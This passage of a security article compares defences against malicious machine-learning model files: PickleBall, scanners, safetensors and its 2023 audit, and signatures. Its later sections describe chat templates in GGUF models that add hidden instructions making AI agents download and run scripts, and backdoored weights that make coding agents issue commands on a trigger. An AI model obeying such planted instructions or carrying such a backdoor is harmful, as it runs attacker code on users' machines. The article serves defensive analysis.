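PickleBall makes a separate allowlist for each kind of model by analyzing the source code of the library that produced the model. It starts with the model's class and finds the types of object that the class can contain, then the types that those can contain, and so on. If a class specifies a function for rebuilding its objects, PickleBall lets the file import and call that function. Otherwise it lets the file import the class and create objects from it, but not call the class as a function. The analysis took a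 median of 14 seconds per library, and the allowlist works until the library changes.

Python code doesn't always show what an object will contain, so the list can miss an import that a legitimate model needs. When a file requests an import that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes a harmless placeholder and continues loading. It raises an error only if code later tries to use the placeholder. This lets a model load even if it contains, say, leftover training records not needed to run it.

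Kellas and colleagues compared PickleBall with PyTorch's loader and two scanners, ModelScan and ModelTracer, on 84 malicious and 252 benign models. ModelScan checks files against a blocklist. ModelTracer loads the file and monitors it for certain requests to the operating system, such as opening a network connection. The comparison did not include Fickling.

| Tool | Malicious models stopped, of 84 | Benign models accepted, of 252 |
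|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 (89.3%) | 236 (93.7%) |
| ModelTracer | 44 (52.4%) | 252 (100%) |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 84 (100%) | 157 (62.3%) |
| PickleBall | 84 (100%) | 201 (79.8%) |

Both restricted loaders stopped all 84 attacks, while both scanners missed some. These attacks are more realistic than the ones in Trail of Bits' test, since 82 came from earlier studies of Hugging Face. Kellas and colleagues built the other two to evade scanners. But none of the 84 was designed to get past an allowlist, so the loaders' perfect scores have the same weakness as Fickling's.

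The figures for benign models depend heavily on which libraries are in the sample. For 11 of the 16 libraries, both loaders accepted every model. PickleBall's advantage came from four others, including flair, for which it loaded 17 of 18 models and PyTorch's loader loaded none. Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 involved two versions of YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models. Most of the YOLO failures occurred because the files referred to some of the library's components by shortened names, which didn't match the full names on PickleBall's list.

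Better analysis could probably fix the naming problem. Until then, someone with a YOLO model that PickleBall refuses has to permit the missing imports by hand or load the file without protection. Kellas and colleagues describe how much work it takes to permit imports safely. Hugging Face's scanner had flagged one of flair's models, with over a million downloads, as suspicious. To establish that the model was harmless, the researchers had to review the file's operations and then read flair's source code to check that the library needed those operations.

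## How strong is the case for safetensors?

A scanner has to classify every pickle file correctly, because one mistake is enough to let an attacker's code run. Trail of Bits argues for replacing pickle with a format that holds only data, whose files don't need to be classified as safe or unsafe. The format's loader reads numbers into memory and has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so an attacker cannot call one from the file.

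In 2021 the firm suggested replacing pickle with JSON, ProtoBuf (Google's compact format for structured data) or ONNX. By 2024 it was recommending safetensors, which Hugging Face designed for storing weights. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), pickle's danger was acceptable while machine learning was a young field, but not once sharing models became central to it.

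### What a safetensors file contains

A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of its header. The header is JSON text that lists each array's name, number type, shape and position. The numbers come last. For example, a file might contain a single array called "weight", with two rows and three columns of 32-bit numbers. Each number takes four bytes, so the array takes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes.

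| Part of the file | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Header length | 8 bytes | the number 62 |
| Header | 62 bytes | {"weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}} |
| Data | 24 bytes | the six numbers |

The loader reads the header and checks that each array starts where the previous one ended. It also checks that the array's length matches its shape:

end − start = (product of the dimensions) × (bytes per number)

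Here both sides equal 24. The loader then passes the program six numbers labelled "weight". The header has no field for a function's name, so it has no equivalent of pickle's GLOBAL and REDUCE. To run code through the file, an attacker would need a bug in the loader.

### The 2023 audit

Trail of Bits looked for such bugs in March 2023, though sources differ on who hired the firm. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, by Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), and Trail of Bits' catalogue entry, *SafeTensors* (2023), both name EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* says that Hugging Face ordered the audit, in close collaboration with EleutherAI and the image-generation company Stability AI. The discrepancy probably doesn't matter much, because the auditors addressed their report to people at all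 three organizations.

The review took two person-weeks and produced ten findings, none of high severity.

| Finding | Severity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Loader does not compare the header with the size of the data | Medium | Loader rejects extra data |
| Size calculation can overflow | Medium | Loader checks for overflow |
| Too few tests with hostile files | Medium | More tests and checks |
| Requests for part of an array can exceed its shape | Low | Library checks the shape |
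| JSON rules are ambiguous | Low | Better documentation |
| Python dependencies have no fixed versions | Low | Versions specified |
| Arrays can have zero size | Informational | Fix withdrawn, because PyTorch produces such arrays |
| Saving can crash on malformed JSON | Informational | Unchecked step removed |
| Arrays can contain infinities and invalid numbers | Informational | Behaviour documented |
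| Tool for converting PyTorch files can run an attacker's code | Undetermined | Warning and confirmation message added |

The auditors highlighted the missing check on the size of the data. In the example, the header accounts for 24 bytes. If an attacker appended a 1,000-byte ZIP archive, the data section would be 1,024 bytes long, but the loader would read the first 24 and ignore the rest. A ZIP program would open the same file as an archive, because the ZIP format allows other data to come first. The file would be a polyglot, valid in both formats.

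Some model formats, including the native format of the machine-learning library Keras, use ZIP archives. An attacker could therefore publish one file that a safetensors loader reads as a harmless model and Keras reads as a backdoored one. To illustrate the problem, Dahlgren and colleagues made their report a polyglot, a PDF that is also a ZIP archive containing four sample files.

Hugging Face changed the loader to reject any file with extra data at the end, so the data section in the example must now be exactly 24 bytes. This change doesn't rule out every polyglot. Many formats start with fixed bytes that identify them, whereas a safetensors file starts with the length of its header. An attacker can choose a length whose bytes match another format's signature, although the library's limit on header size excludes some of these lengths. The auditors recommended adding a signature and a version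 number to safetensors before more people adopted it.

The overflow finding concerned the check on an array's length. Suppose the header declares a single row of 2⁶² + 6 numbers in place of the 2-by-3 array. At four bytes each, those numbers would take up 2⁶⁴ + 24 bytes. A 64-bit integer can't hold a value that large, so the result wraps around to 24 and the array passes the check. A program that later tried to use the missing numbers could crash.

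Two safetensors loaders could read the same file differently if its JSON header is ambiguous. If a name appears twice in the header, Hugging Face's library rejects the file, Python's built-in JSON reader keeps the last entry, and a popular reader for the Go language keeps the first. Hugging Face responded by improving the documentation, which helps only if other developers follow it. The auditors counted nine of the ten findings as resolved, but Hugging Face resolved three of those with documentation or a warning.

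The audit found no way for an attacker to run code by getting someone to load a safetensors file. The clients, EleutherAI and its partners, concluded that the format was ready to become the default. The auditors went only as far as calling it a "safer" format. Before Hugging Face made its fixes, they rated the library's memory safety strong but its arithmetic, data handling and documentation weak. They cautioned that a time-limited review cannot find every flaw, and EleutherAI accepts that nobody can prove a library has none. The clients' conclusion seems right as a choice between safetensors and pickle, because even a flawed data loader is better than a format that runs code by design.

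### What Guido has said

Guido was the audit's account manager and is not one of its four named engineers. He described his advice to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, in *How AI will affect cybersecurity* (July 2023).

*[Correction: the sentence just above should end: "in an article titled *How AI will affect cybersecurity*."]*

Guido told the commission's technology committee that AI would make certain attacks dramatically easier, and that restricting access to models would not work because capable open ones were already available. He suggested further study of supply-chain security but did not discuss file formats. A May 2024 report to the CFTC on AI in finance lists him as a member of the subcommittee that wrote it. Its five recommendations cover consultation, risk management, regulation and staff expertise. The technical argument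 for replacing pickle comes from the posts and the audit that Guido's staff wrote.

### What researchers would lose

In 2021 Trail of Bits presented the switch to a safer format as an easy win. Nelson Elhage, a software engineer, used to think that pickle had almost no valid uses, but became more sympathetic after working in machine learning. He explains why in *What's with ML software and pickles?*, a post on his blog, Made of Bugs.

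Elhage imagines a researcher testing many variations on a new model. She has to send each one to a computing cluster, save its progress in case the hardware fails, and reload it later for evaluation. Pickle lets her save the whole object in one step, including any new parts she has invented. With a data-only format, she would have to write a description of the model and code to rebuild it, then revise both whenever she tried something new. Most of her experiments will fail and she will throw the code away, so much of this effort would be wasted. The security risk is also lower, because she and her colleagues made the files themselves.

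Safetensors replaces only part of what researchers use pickle for. It stores named arrays, while they often want to save nested dictionaries or whole Python objects. Elhage nevertheless considers it an excellent foundation for more convenient formats. He defends pickle only for internal research, and worries that researchers will carry the habit into tools and published models. He notes that most PyTorch weight files need only lists and dictionaries of text and arrays. So the switch was probably an easy improvement for published weights, but not for experiments in progress.

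Safetensors also has practical advantages that give developers a reason to switch even if they don't worry about security. EleutherAI says it loads about 100 times faster than other formats on an ordinary processor. A program can load just part of an array, which helps when splitting a large model across several machines. The same file also works in PyTorch and TensorFlow.

After the audit, Hugging Face began installing safetensors along with Transformers, its widely used library for running models. In April 2026 it handed the project to the PyTorch Foundation, which also hosts PyTorch. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) cites security and performance as reasons for the move. Qin and colleagues found a low share of pickle in popular new repositories, which suggests that safetensors is replacing pickle.

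### Attacks that do not need pickle

Because a safetensors file contains no code, the code that defines the model's structure has to come from somewhere else. It is often part of a library the user already has, but the model's publisher can also supply Python files alongside the weights.

The AI agent that JFrog caught in November 2026 took advantage of this. According to ThreatRoundup, the settings file of its fake Llama model directed Transformers to malicious Python files in the same repository. If a user had allowed Transformers to run the repository's code, the payload would have run before Transformers read any weights. The repository also contained two malicious pickle files, which PyTorch's restricted loader blocks. Five hours later, the same account published a second model that had no weights, so banning pickle would not have stopped it. Hugging Face's site showed no warning for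 the second model.

Pluto Security's *unauthenticated remote code execution in huggingface transformers via config injection* describes a flaw that let a malicious model run code even when the user had not allowed it. Refusing permission should have prevented this kind of attack. The flaw entered Transformers in August 2025, and Hugging Face fixed it in version 5.3.0 in March 2026. Underhill (2026) points out in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* that users of the affected versions only had to load the model for its code to run.

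Converting old models is another weak point, because the converter has to load the pickle file first. Dahlgren and colleagues warned that an attacker could upload a malicious PyTorch model and run code on Hugging Face's servers if the site used the conversion tool without protection, though they didn't know whether it did. In 2024 HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could compromise a Hugging Face conversion service. A user who downloads a safetensors copy of an old model therefore depends on the security of whoever converted it.

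GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers, also doesn't use pickle. Each file includes a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the text the model reads. Many GGUF programs run the template in a restricted engine that cannot reach the operating system, but the template can still add instructions that the user never sees. Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models, which had 2,428 downloads in total. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), three were meant to make AI agents download and run a script. The other two came from the campaign that hid malware inside the model file.

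In those two files, the attacker had added the malware after the weights, in a part of the file that GGUF loaders never read. The safetensors loader would have rejected both files because of the check that Hugging Face added after the audit. But safetensors would not have prevented the template attacks, because safetensors models use the same kind of chat template and keep it in a separate file.

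### Backdoors in the weights

An attacker can also train a backdoor into the weights, so that the model misbehaves only when a chosen trigger is present. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) covers backdoors in LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons for customizing a model without retraining all of it. An adapter supplies two smaller matrices, B and A, for each weight matrix W that it changes, and the program uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while B and A in an adapter of rank 16 contain 131,072 in total, or 0.8% as many.

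People share adapters as safetensors files, and a backdoored adapter can still be a valid file. The loader checks the size and position of each array, but the backdoor depends on the values in the arrays. CrowdStrike's researchers have developed a two-stage method for detecting such adapters before a company deploys them.

A backdoor can also lead to code execution if the model controls an agent that can run commands. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that attackers can hijack coding agents by poisoning their training data or the saved model. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) demonstrates a version that would be especially hard to test for, because the same weights behaved normally on an NVIDIA graphics processor but triggered a command on an Apple computer. Different chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation, and CertiK trained the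 model so that this difference determined whether it requested the command.

Trail of Bits' argument still holds for loading a model, since none of these models runs code when a program reads its weights. The danger comes later, when an application acts on the model's output. Restricting what an agent may do is a better defence against that danger than changing the file format.

### What a signature adds

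A digital signature can show whether someone has replaced a publisher's weights with altered ones, which safetensors cannot do. The publisher computes a hash of the file, a kind of checksum, and signs it with a secret key. The user computes the hash again and checks it against the signature with the publisher's public key. If anyone has changed even one bit since the publisher signed the file, the check fails. This works for both pickle and safetensors, as long as the user knows which key to trust and nobody has stolen the secret one.

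The publisher needs to sign the whole repository, because an attacker can leave the weights alone and change the template or the Python files. Converting a pickle file to safetensors changes its bytes, so the original signature does not apply to the converted copy, and the user has to trust whoever signed that copy.

Signatures don't protect users from a dishonest publisher. The attacker behind the GGUF malware uploaded the models first and rewrote their templates later, and could have signed both versions. A user who had recorded the hash of the first version and refused any other would have avoided the harmful template, though the file would still have contained the unused malware. Elhage suggests a similar check for pickle, in which Python would load only files whose hashes are on an approved list.

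Hashes can also help people find copies of a known malicious file. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five GGUF repositories that Düzgün found, but KIberblick used a hash to identify an exact copy of one model on Ollama, another site for downloading models. However, neither a hash nor a signature would help against CertiK's attack, because the file is identical on both machines.
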